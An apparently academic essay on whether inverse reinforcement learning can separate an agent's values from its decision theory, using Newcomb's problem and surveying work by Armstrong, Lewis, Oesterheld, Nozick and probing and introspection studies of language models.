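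*Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* rejects an agent's internal evaluations as evidence on the grounds that they are too close to the values themselves, but that closeness should be an advantage. The difficulty is knowing which of the agent's computations are evaluations and what they evaluate.

Suppose a researcher examines the internals of a one-boxer and finds three numbers: 990,000 for taking only the opaque box, 11,000 for taking both boxes and 0 for walking away. These numbers fit an EDT agent that likes money. They also fit a CDT agent that likes money, is 99 per cent sure that the opaque box is full, and values leaving the thousand behind at 980,000 dollars. Walking away also leaves the thousand behind, so relative to walking away, this agent values one box at 990,000 and both boxes at 990,000 + 1,000 − 980,000, or 11,000.

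These numbers are values for actions, which already reflect the agent's decision theory, so they don't settle the matter. The learner needs the agent's values for outcomes, such as what a million dollars is worth to it however it gets the money. Changing the predictor's accuracy, q, is one way to tell the two kinds of value apart. If q drops from 0.99 to 0.51, an EDT agent's value for one-boxing drops from 990,000 to 510,000, but its value for a million dollars stays the same.

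A researcher who found the outcome values and could edit them could identify the decision theory directly. Suppose she adds 100,000 to the value of each outcome that includes the million. An EDT agent's preference for one-boxing grows by (2q − 1) × 100,000, or 98,000 at q = 0.99. A CDT agent's preference doesn't change, because the edit raises the value of both options equally. This test works even if she didn't know beforehand what the agent wanted.

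Some agents have no outcome values to find. The learning agents that Bell and colleagues studied store only an average payoff for each action. Psychologists make a similar distinction between goal-directed action and habit. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes Dickinson's definition, under which a goal-directed action depends on a representation of the causal relationship between the action and its outcome and a representation of the outcome's current value. But an EDT agent one-boxes because of a link that it knows isn't causal, so under a strict reading of the definition, its one-boxing isn't goal-directed.

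### Labelling the parts

Even complete knowledge of an agent's algorithm does not determine which part of it to call its values. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access. "Black-box" access gives the policy. "White-box" access gives the algorithm, but not what its parts mean. "Structured white-box" access also gives labels for those parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

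Many algorithms produce the same policy, and the same algorithm can be labelled in many ways. In Armstrong's diagram of an agent, one could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing any arrows. One could also shrink both parts until they only pass information along, and label nearly the whole agent as the action selector. Armstrong points out that this labelling is simpler than a reasonable one, because it doesn't require specifying the boundaries between parts. It closely resembles the degenerate planner that follows π whatever the reward function. The negated pair also still fits, because one can always label the numbers an agent maximises as dislikes.

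Choosing among the labels requires what Armstrong calls structural assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. This assumption would help in Newcomb's problem because if a researcher tells the agent that the predictor has become less accurate, the parts that change at once are probably not its values. Armstrong hopes that a few such assumptions will be enough, but admits that people's beliefs, preferences and biases may be too entangled to separate even with many examples. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests having a machine treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. When a commenter asked whether this would yield the right assumptions, the reply was that it would not, but that it would probably come closer than other approaches.

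Another commenter asked whether preferences need to be part of the agent, or could instead be something that observers calculate from many of its parts. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thought they might still be a natural one. A third commenter supported this with the example of two hockey teams switching ends. A description that separates what each team wants from how it plays has to change in only one place when they switch. Similarly, a decision theory might be a good summary of how an agent chooses without being an identifiable component of the agent.

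### Reading goals from a neural network

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for these things in a real network. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the network's internal activity. The better kind of probe identified around 70 per cent of the squares, and its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average.

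On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves were right for the grid that the probe had reconstructed. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model placed little value on reaching the goal, when it may have had mistaken beliefs about where things were. Probes could therefore help with the agent's beliefs, the third unknown. But the evidence is mixed, because over all moves the reconstructed grid accounted for only 82.5 per cent of the model's choices, while the true grid accounted for about 87 per cent.

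Arghal and colleagues told the model its goal and trained the probes on the goal's true position, so the probes did not discover what the model valued. In another test, they put a useless key in the grid. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It could have valued the key or expected to need it, and a map of the key's position wouldn't show which.

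A probe's results also depend on when it is used. Before the model reasoned about its move, one probe could reconstruct about 75 per cent of the grid, and another could predict the next move 41.5 per cent of the time. After the reasoning, just before the model acted, the first probe could reconstruct less of the grid (60 per cent), but the second could predict the move more often (66.5 per cent).

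A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats interventions as an important check on whether a representation plays a causal role. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the network's activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once. Changing single layers at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. Editing the value an agent assigns to a million dollars would require much finer control.

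A network trained only to predict behaviour can also represent the goals behind it. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that a model trained on unlabelled records of goal-directed behaviour came to represent the subgoals, which probes could decode with about 50 per cent accuracy. A model like Centaur might represent people's goals in the same way. But training the probe requires some cases in which the subgoals are already known.

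Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that an agent's goals can be read from its internals. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and a goal may lie partly outside the agent, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Classifying many networks by their raw weights is harder than reading the activity of a single network, so this result doesn't rule out what Arghal and colleagues did. But it suggests that a probe trained on artificial CDT and EDT agents may fail on any agent that implements those theories differently.

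### What people say

Asking is much easier than probing, and some questions avoid decision theory. Suppose a learner asks a woman how pleased she would be to find an extra million dollars in her bank account. She has no actions to rank, so her answer doesn't depend on whether she follows CDT, EDT or FDT. The learner could infer her values from her answer, then use her choice in Newcomb's problem as evidence of her decision theory.

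But speech is also behaviour, so the theorems in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* apply to it. A planner that makes a woman earn money although she hates it can also make her say that she likes it. The learner therefore has to assume that people usually mean what they say. This normative assumption is modest, but it is least reliable when she could gain from her answer.

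Her reasons are harder to interpret than her values. If she says she took one box "because that way the million would be there", she could follow EDT or FDT, or she could follow CDT and believe her choice affects the box. She would also have to say whether she thinks the contents were already fixed. Even then, her answers might fit none of the theories. This was true of some two-boxers, who told Greene and colleagues that they would rather learn they had taken the thousand.

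*Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested whether language models can accurately describe their own decision-making. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were trained to choose on behalf of fictional characters, using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models then had to state the weights. Their reports correlated with the weights that actually drove their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 in new domains.

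*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains why the models' reports weren't guesses. The weights on the attributes were random, so the models couldn't have inferred them from common sense, and untrained models' reports were almost unrelated to them. The models also chose and reported in separate sessions, so they couldn't work the weights out from their own choices. But they may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves instead of observing how they decide, and that fact could go out of date if the way they decide later changed. They also reported only how much they cared about each attribute, not whether they treated their own acts as evidence.

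### Inferring values from other values

People never get to act on most of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that anyone can tell that a stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, without having seen him near one. Observers can do this because people value many things as means to other things. If Miriam gets a flu shot, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu. The second inference goes from one value to another. Ordinary IRL might stop at the first inference and conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

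De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake, and the sum runs over the further outcomes x that o affects. In a simplified version,

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x | o) + V(not x) × P(not x | o)] − [V(x) × P(x | not o) + V(not x) × P(not x | not o)]

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth −10 − (−30), or 20, to her. If she were already immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her.

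De Font-Reaulx adds that the full version should replace o with do(o), and the conditional probabilities with probabilities of statements such as "if o were to occur, x would occur". This makes sense for vaccines, because it excludes correlations that the vaccine doesn't cause. But CDT weighs outcomes the same way, so applying the formula to Newcomb's problem reproduces the original dispute. If o is taking only the opaque box, the simplified version makes one-boxing worth (0.99 − 0.01) × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 979,000 more than two-boxing. In the causal version, the million contributes nothing, so the difference is −1,000.

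Suppose a one-boxer tells the learner that taking one box is worth 979,000 dollars more to her than taking both. A learner that uses the causal version can account for this only by setting r(o) at 980,000. It will infer that she values taking one box for its own sake, and will predict that she gives up the thousand dollars even when a coin toss decides what is in the opaque box.

The rational structure that de Font-Reaulx relies on is therefore partly a decision theory. He cites a large body of neuroscience to support the idea that brains compute expected values, but CDT, EDT and FDT all do this, so that evidence doesn't favour any of them. The theories usually agree about scorpions and vaccines, and in such cases a learner could use the method to infer many values that choices never reveal. The learner would also have to know the person's beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine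 should do for someone who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it harmless, and the same question arises for someone who one-boxes because she thinks her choice fills the box.

### Approval and its two decision theories

An "approval-directed" agent chooses whatever it expects an overseer to score most highly. An agent trained by reinforcement learning is similar, with the reward function in the overseer's place. Oesterheld (2019) shows in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that two decision theories guide such an agent. The agent uses one to choose the action that maximises its score, and the overseer uses one to calculate that action's expected utility.

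Let a be the action, o what the overseer observes, and U the utility that the overseer wants the agent to produce. The overseer's score is

EDT overseer: E[U | a, o]

CDT overseer: E[U | do(a), o]

An EDT agent maximises E[score | a], and a CDT agent maximises E[score | do(a)]. Which of the two theories prevails depends on what the overseer sees.

Suppose first that the overseer sees how much money the agent has won in Newcomb's problem. Neither kind of overseer then has anything left to estimate, so both give a score equal to the winnings. The agent is in effect trying to win money, so it takes one box if it follows EDT and both if it follows CDT.

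Now suppose the winnings go into a hidden investment and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. With q at 0.99, an EDT overseer gives a score of 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. The agent's action causes this score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. A CDT overseer thinks the action doesn't affect the million and gives 1,000 more for taking both, so every agent takes both.

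| The overseer sees | Overseer's theory | CDT agent takes | EDT agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the winnings | CDT or EDT | both boxes | one box |
| only the action | CDT | both boxes | both boxes |
| only the action | EDT | one box | one box |

An observer of an approval-directed agent has to know what the agent's overseer saw. If the overseer saw only the action, one-boxing is evidence of the overseer's decision theory, not the agent's.

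The scores could also help a learner infer the overseer's values. A score that the overseer gives after seeing the winnings depends on how much the overseer likes money, not on any decision theory. Once the learner has inferred how much the overseer likes money, it can request a score based on the action alone. If the overseer likes money and scores one-boxing higher than two-boxing, it appears to use EDT. Together, the two kinds of score seem to supply the two equations that are missing according to the circularity argument.

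Oesterheld describes a problem for an overseer who scores the agent. Followers of CDT and EDT agree that, after the fact, a one-boxer has probably won more. A causal decision theorist who honestly estimates how much utility the agent achieved will therefore score one-boxing more highly, and so train the agent to act against her own theory. To avoid this, she has to give a score that she knows is a poor estimate. The learner would need to know whether she was scoring the probable outcome or the quality of the choice.

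Oesterheld's proof covers single decisions by agents that already understand their situation and how the overseer scores them. It leaves out logical dependence between copies of a computation, and hence FDT, although he expects the result to generalise. He also doesn't work out cases in which the overseer learns from both the action and the world. Oesterheld advises designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices to have the overseer give its score before making new observations of the world. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning.

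### Finding out that an inference is wrong

Steinhardt and Evans warned that testing a learner's predictions doesn't test the values it infers. A mistake about values may therefore go undetected until the learner acts on it. If this objection holds, a method for extracting values would have to get both psychology and decision theory right at the first attempt. The objection also applies to probes, interviews and scores, since a learner can misinterpret any of them without detecting the error.

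Researchers can check a method by testing it on agents whose values they chose. Shah and colleagues did this with simulated demonstrators. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses the random-weights design and measures separately whether a model's choices follow the intended weights and whether its reports match the weights behind its actual choices. A report can therefore be faithful even if the training didn't fully work. A similar experiment could instil a known decision theory along with known values and test whether a probe or an interview recovers both.

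Success on such agents would be evidence about people only if people were similar in the relevant ways. *Self-Interpretability* also tested weights that had not been instilled. Training the two models to report the instilled weights improved their reports about characters who did not appear in that training, for example about which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other. But because nobody had set these weights, the researchers estimated them from the models' choices by logistic regression, which for two options is equivalent to the softmax rule. The reports were therefore checked against weights that had themselves been inferred from behaviour under an assumed model of choice. This is probably harmless for cereals, but the original problem would return in a choice that involves a predictor.

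People can also object. If a helper decides that the one-boxer hates money and starts giving hers away, she will object. A learner can use her objection if it treats objections as evidence of its own mistakes, but that is another normative assumption, and the helper may already have given away some of her money.

An easier check is to compare several kinds of evidence. If a learner assumes CDT and infers from one-boxing that a woman hates money, the inference is contradicted when she says that she likes it. Agreement is less informative, because the methods may share an assumption. For the one-boxer, reading her action values under CDT implied a scruple worth 980,000 dollars, and asking her and applying the causal formula implied a love of one-boxing worth exactly the same amount. These results agree only because both methods assumed CDT.

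## Whether a decision theory can be separated from values

The one-boxer in *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* follows FDT because agilecaveman stipulated it, but no one can stipulate a real person's decision theory. A woman who takes one box might follow EDT and want the million, or she might follow CDT and have a scruple about taking both boxes that is worth 980,000 dollars to her. Calling the second description a mistake assumes that something about her makes the first one true. If nothing does, both descriptions fit the same person, and a learner that tries to infer her decision theory may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

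### Putting the act into the outcome

Decision theories rank actions by the value of their outcomes, but they leave open how finely to describe an outcome. "A million dollars" is one description, and "a million dollars, won by leaving a thousand behind" is a finer one. If outcomes can include the act itself, a CDT agent can match an EDT agent in every problem. Let U be the EDT agent's values, and give the CDT agent the values

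U′(o, a) = U(o) + E[U | A = a] − E[U | do(A = a)]

where o is what the agent gets and a is what it did. The CDT agent averages U′ over the outcomes that its action would cause. The average of U(o) is then E[U | do(A = a)], which cancels the last term and leaves E[U | A = a], EDT's value for the action. In Newcomb's problem, with q at 0.99 and an agent that is 99 per cent sure the opaque box is empty, the two added terms come to 980,000 for taking one box and 0 for taking both. Swapping the two terms lets an EDT agent imitate a CDT agent in the same way.

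Varying the stakes can reveal a fixed preference for one-boxing, but it can't reveal U′, because the value that U′ adds to one-boxing changes with the stakes. This is a strange way to value an action, since the agent has to estimate the predictor's accuracy before it knows how much extra value it places on taking one box, and that extra value is zero if the predictor guesses at random. The agent must calculate the value EDT gives to the action before it can calculate U′, so "CDT with the values U′" seems to be another description of EDT.

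In *Rejecting Representationalism* (published in 2011 as *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*), Meacham and Weisberg object to this way of saving a theory. Some people drive three miles further to buy petrol that is ten cents a gallon cheaper, although the extra petrol costs more than they save. Many would cross town to save 10 dollars on a 50-dollar grocery bill, but not on a 2,295-dollar computer. One could always explain these choices by a love of bargains. But if utility includes every impulse and habit that affects a choice, it becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and the claim that people maximise it is trivial. Utility defined this way is also a poor guide for a helper, which would drive the extra three miles on their behalf.

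### Symbolic utility

Some values that people attach to acts are real, however. A man who has given up smoking may refuse a single cigarette because it would stand for going back to the habit. Nozick used the term "symbolic utility" for the value an act has because of what it stands for, regardless of its consequences.

Nozick returned to Newcomb's problem in 1974 and in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. The book grew partly out of his 1991 Tanner Lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*. By then he no longer chose between the causal and evidential theories. According to a review in the magazine Reason, *Evolution in Action*, he thought that neither solution deserved complete confidence, and therefore took something from each. The forum post *Nozick's Dilemma* describes how he then added symbolic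 utility as a third term:

decision value of a = W₁ × (CDT's value for a) + W₂ × (EDT's value for a) + W₃ × (symbolic value of a)

The weights W₁, W₂ and W₃ measure how much each consideration counts. To see what such an agent does in Newcomb's problem, let the first two weights add up to 1, and call the second one e. Let s be the sum in the transparent box, and let v be the symbolic value of leaving it there, already multiplied by its weight. Taking one box is then better by

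e × (2q − 1) × 1,000,000 − s + v

In Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes of 1,000 and 1,000,000 dollars, a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time and no symbolic value, the agent takes one box if it gives evidential expected utility more than about 0.1 per cent of the weight. A person could therefore take one box while giving almost all the weight to causal expected utility.

If v is 0, this is the same formula as for the causal decision theorist who suspects that her choice affects the forecast. The same choices therefore fit either a mixture of two theories or a single theory combined with uncertainty about causation. Nozick's proposal also changes the learner's task, because the learner has to estimate weights instead of picking one theory from a list. Changing the predictor's accuracy would separate e from v only if v stayed the same, and it might not, since refusing 1,000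 dollars may symbolize restraint while refusing 900,000 may symbolize recklessness.

### Other descriptions of the same preferences

Economists and philosophers often use representation theorems to infer beliefs and values from choices. A typical theorem requires an agent's preferences to meet certain conditions, for instance that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Given those conditions, the agent's preferences maximise expected utility for exactly one set of probabilities and one utility function. Meacham and Weisberg note that this is a simplification, since Leonard Savage's theorem leaves the zero and the unit of utility open, and Jeffrey's doesn't guarantee unique probabilities. Such a theorem seems to be what a learner needs, since it would yield beliefs and values together.

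The uniqueness depends on assuming expected utility in the first place. Zynda showed this in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000): without that assumption, the same preferences are also compatible with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. A scale of belief from 1 to 10 is enough to see how. Let

b = 1 + 9 × P

so that an agent believes an impossible thing to degree 1, a certain thing to degree 10, and each result of a fair coin toss to degree 5.5. The two results add up to 11, although it is certain that one of them will happen, so these numbers are not probabilities on any scale. Now suppose the agent ranks its options by the sum of (b − 1) × U over the possible outcomes. Every total is nine times the expected utility, so it prefers exactly what an ordinary maximiser of expected utility prefers.

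This could describe a different kind of mind, or it could describe the same mind in different terms, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats this question as the one to settle before saying what it means for degrees of belief to be real. In the example, the temperature comparison seems right, because b and P carry the same information and one can always convert between them.

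The two descriptions of the one-boxer are harder to treat this way. If she has a fixed fondness for one-boxing, she will leave the thousand behind even after learning that the predictor is a fraud, whereas an EDT agent won't, so the two want different things. A CDT agent with the values U′ would respond to the news exactly as the EDT agent does, so there is a better case for calling these two agents the same. But unlike a change of scale, the conversion to U′ moves part of the agent's beliefs about the predictor into its values. A learner that passed U′ on to a helper would also pass on those beliefs, including any that are false.

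### Karl and the meaning of "want"

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, considers an observer with none of the practical limits of IRL. The observer knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move in other circumstances and what all his particles are doing. The observer has to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis's real question is how the physical facts make it true that Karl wants one thing and not another, rather than how anyone could find this out.

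Lewis answers that words such as "believe" and "want" get their meaning from common-sense principles about people, and that Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever fits those principles well enough. Two of his six principles matter most here. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. In decision theory's terms, his actions should maximize expected utility. The Principle of Charity requires Karl to believe and want what we would in his place, with allowances for his different evidence and upbringing. He may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

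If Lewis is right, the hypothesis that a person always minimises their reward can't explain anybody's behaviour, although Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as a rival explanation. Something that steers a person away from an outcome at every opportunity doesn't count as a desire for it. A learner still has to start by assuming that people don't always minimise their reward, since it can't learn this from observation. But the assumption is then part of what the designer means by "values", rather than an arbitrary choice among hypotheses that fit equally well.

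The choice between CDT and EDT is harder for Lewis. In 1974 he referred readers to Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* for the details of expected utility, and Jeffrey's formula is the evidential one. Lewis later defended CDT and two-boxing. Read literally with Jeffrey's formula, his principle would classify a two-boxer who wants money as irrational, or as someone who doesn't want money. Lewis thought he could rely on decision theory because it only systematises platitudes that everyone accepts. But platitudes don't settle the choice between CDT and EDT, because it is a platitude that one should take an extra thousand dollars when doing so can't affect anything else, and nearly as much a platitude that one should do what nearly always makes people rich.

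Charity can instead help separate an agent's decision theory from her values. If the Rationalization Principle accepts either theory, the interpreter can attribute EDT to the one-boxer, CDT to the two-boxer, and an ordinary liking for money to both. Few of us would have a scruple worth 980,000 dollars in their place. The learner with a strong prior that people like money made a similar inference, but for Lewis such reasoning partly defines what the woman wants. The danger is that charity makes unusual people look ordinary. A nun who leaves the thousand because of a vow of poverty may seem to be an evidential decision theorist seeking the million, at least until the interpreter sees her refuse cash elsewhere.

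Lewis accepted that some questions about desires have no definite answer. When no interpretation satisfies every principle, several compromises may do equally well, and he gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refused to accept that two different sets of beliefs and desires could each fit perfectly. A proof that they did would convince him only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He acknowledged that this was a statement of faith by calling it a credo, and it doesn't help a learner find the missing constraints.

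In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) revised the view so that what a person wants depends partly on how other people work. He compares people with a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state stores a particular number. If one 58C is defective and this state lacks its usual effects, the state still stores that number because of what it does in other 58Cs. Similarly, a person wants fame if she is in the state that works as a desire for fame in most members of her kind. A learner that took this approach would fit one scheme to many people at once, and it could attribute a desire for money to someone whose own choices suggest otherwise. However, it would need information about people's internal states and a way to determine who belongs to the same kind. Lewis admits that people might differ so much that a person is the only member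 of her kind.

If several schemes tie, Lewis suggests that one may credit Karl either with only the attitudes they share or with every attitude in any of them. The first option is much safer for a helper. Both descriptions of the one-boxer include a liking for money but only one includes a scruple, so the helper would credit him with the liking for money and not the scruple.

### What the agent actually computes

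Meacham and Weisberg take the opposite view, that a description can fit all of an agent's preferences and still be false. A bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. In one of their examples, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, then exchanges his beliefs and values for those of his enemy Moriarty while somehow keeping his old preferences. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, though they no longer match his beliefs and values. In another, Jones wants nothing more than to drink the old whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink, and an observer can represent him as a puritan who wanted to pour it away.

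For a realist of this kind, whether a one-boxer follows EDT depends on how she reached her decision. She used EDT if she considered how likely the million was given each choice, but not if she ignored that and took one box because she disliked looking greedy. On this view, even a perfect model of her behaviour can leave open which decision theory she used, so the learner has a reason to look at evidence other than her choices.

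Emotions are another source of evidence about what an agent believes and wants. Meacham and Weisberg point out that beliefs and desires are connected with fear, anger, memory and perception as well as with preference. Many people would sooner leave a room than brush a cockroach off a desk, although they know it is harmless. An observer who looked only at their behavior would conclude that they thought the cockroach was dangerous or that they strongly wanted to be elsewhere. Similarly, a one-boxer's facial expression when she finds the box empty may be better evidence of what she wanted than her choice was.

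However, the realist can't promise that the learner will find CDT or EDT. Meacham and Weisberg review experiments in which people reliably violate expected utility. They report that psychologists have had more success with other models, such as prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses differently and misjudge probabilities. People whose choices involve several shortcuts may have no single decision theory. Armstrong's levels of access also showed that someone who has read off the whole algorithm still has to decide which part of it to call values. Lewis's principles could help with that decision, so the two positions are less opposed in practice than in principle. The learner can use what the agent computes to reject some descriptions, and use charity to label what is left.

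### Two-boxing from impatience

In at least one setting, taking both boxes can be a matter of values. Two contributors to an online forum discussed an agent that plays Newcomb's game repeatedly and cares much more about today than tomorrow. Suppose the predictor's first forecast is arbitrary, and afterwards it fills the box each day only if the agent took one box the day before. Taking one box today then means the box will be filled tomorrow, so a CDT agent will take both boxes only if it values tomorrow's money at less than a thousandth of today's.

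One contributor thought such an agent was getting what it wanted, because by its own standards no agent that ever took one box would do better. The other compared the agent to a hyperbolic discounter, since it could imagine the strategy of one-boxing and regret not having followed it. They agreed that impatience justifies two-boxing if the first forecast is arbitrary, but disagreed about a predictor that can study the agent's program and get even the first round right. With such a predictor, an agent known to take one box would find the million on the first day, so impatience is no reason to take both.

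The first contributor replied that the agent would need some way to learn that the predictor was so good. It might learn this from many earlier encounters, but it would then come to model one-boxing as a cause of the predictor's cooperation, so its one-boxing would be causal reasoning. This is another case in which a difference between decision theories becomes a difference between beliefs.

When an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly and today's choice affects tomorrow's forecast, it may two-box only because it discounts future payoffs steeply, in which case the learner can't infer anything about its decision theory from that choice. Impatience can't explain two-boxing if the game is played once and pays out immediately.

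### Values that are not a single number

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question IRL's assumption that a utility function can represent what a person values. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as kindness or courage, and that they can't always weigh those values on one scale. They also argue that rationality doesn't require anyone to maximise expected utility. A woman may leave the thousand because taking it would be greedy, and have no idea how many dollars it would take to change her mind. In that case, there would be no value of v in Nozick's sum for a learner to infer.

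This criticism applies more to the scruple than to the million. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale, and a game for money is close to such a task. To learn people's biases along with their preferences, they suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. That assumption would count against interpreting an agent as working to defeat its own aims. It would hardly distinguish CDT from EDT, since the calculations in Newcomb's problem are about equally easy under both.

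Their alternative is to align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and to have the people affected negotiate those standards. They present this as a research agenda, supported by fairly brief arguments. It changes the purpose of inferring values. An assistant would use what it knows of a person's preferences to do its job well, which might include asking before it acts on them.

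### Which theory a helper should act on

Suppose a learner has correctly concluded that a woman likes money and follows CDT, so she takes both boxes even though she very much wants the million. She now sends a helper to play for her. The helper could use her decision theory, the one she would endorse after reflection, or its own.

Much depends on whose choice the predictor forecast, and when. The table assumes that forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time and that an EDT helper decides for itself instead of copying the person it helps.

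| The predictor forecast | CDT, when she sets up the helper | CDT, when the helper faces the boxes | EDT, when the helper faces the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| her choice, before she sent the helper | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes |
| the helper's choice, before she had any say in it | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| the helper's choice, after she set it up | one box | both boxes | one box |

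In the first row, the helper should take both boxes, even according to EDT. The predictor expected her to take both, so the opaque box is probably empty, and the helper's choice is no evidence about what the predictor expected her to do. Under EDT, the expected value is 11,000 dollars for taking both boxes and 10,000 dollars for taking only the opaque one. An EDT helper that took one box because EDT agents do so in Newcomb's problem would be misapplying the theory.

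The usual reason for using her theory is that the money and the decision are hers. She would take both boxes herself, and she will object if she sees the helper leave 1,000 dollars behind. But in the third row, her theory leads to two different choices. If she applies it while setting up the helper, her choice can still affect the forecast, so under CDT she should send a helper that will take one box. If the helper applies the same theory at the boxes, the forecast has already been made, so it takes both. An instruction to "use her decision theory" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies when to apply the theory.

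Using the decision theory she would endorse on reflection is hard, though it sounds more respectful than overruling her. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, and in a study by Greene and colleagues, the way the problem was presented swayed participants. The theory she would endorse may depend on which arguments she hears first, and the helper would need to know still more about how she thinks to predict her response to them.

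One kind of reflection is easier to predict. If she uses CDT to judge which rule is best to follow from today, she will choose to take one box whenever the forecast is still to come and both boxes whenever it has already happened. This rule gives the answers in the first column of the table. It gets her the million in the third row without relying on any theory she rejects, but it leaves the second row in dispute.

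There, a helper that follows EDT would take one box on her behalf and expect to gain her 979,000 dollars. This combines her values with the helper's decision theory, which makes sense only if values and decision theory are separate. Her liking for money is fairly separate, because the learner can infer it from choices on which the theories agree. A symbolic value inferred from her behaviour with predictors would not be, because the learner would have inferred a different value if it had assumed a different theory. The helper could also be wrong about decision theory, in which case it loses her 1,000 dollars each time it plays.

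A helper that isn't sure which theory is right might weigh them as Nozick did. With only 1 per cent of the weight on EDT, taking one box comes out ahead by

0.01 × 979,000 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 8,800

so a slight doubt about CDT is enough to overrule her. She could fairly complain that the sum is rigged. In her view the 979,000 doesn't measure anything that the helper can bring about for her, only how pleased she should be to hear what it did, and she sees no reason to trade real dollars against good news.

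The helper's role matters too. Someone instructed to place a bet for her should place the bet she asked for. A trustee whose job is to make her richer has more freedom to disagree with her, but ought to tell her so. If the predictor hasn't yet made its forecast, either of them would do best to raise the matter immediately, because at that point CDT, EDT and FDT all favour sending a one-boxer.
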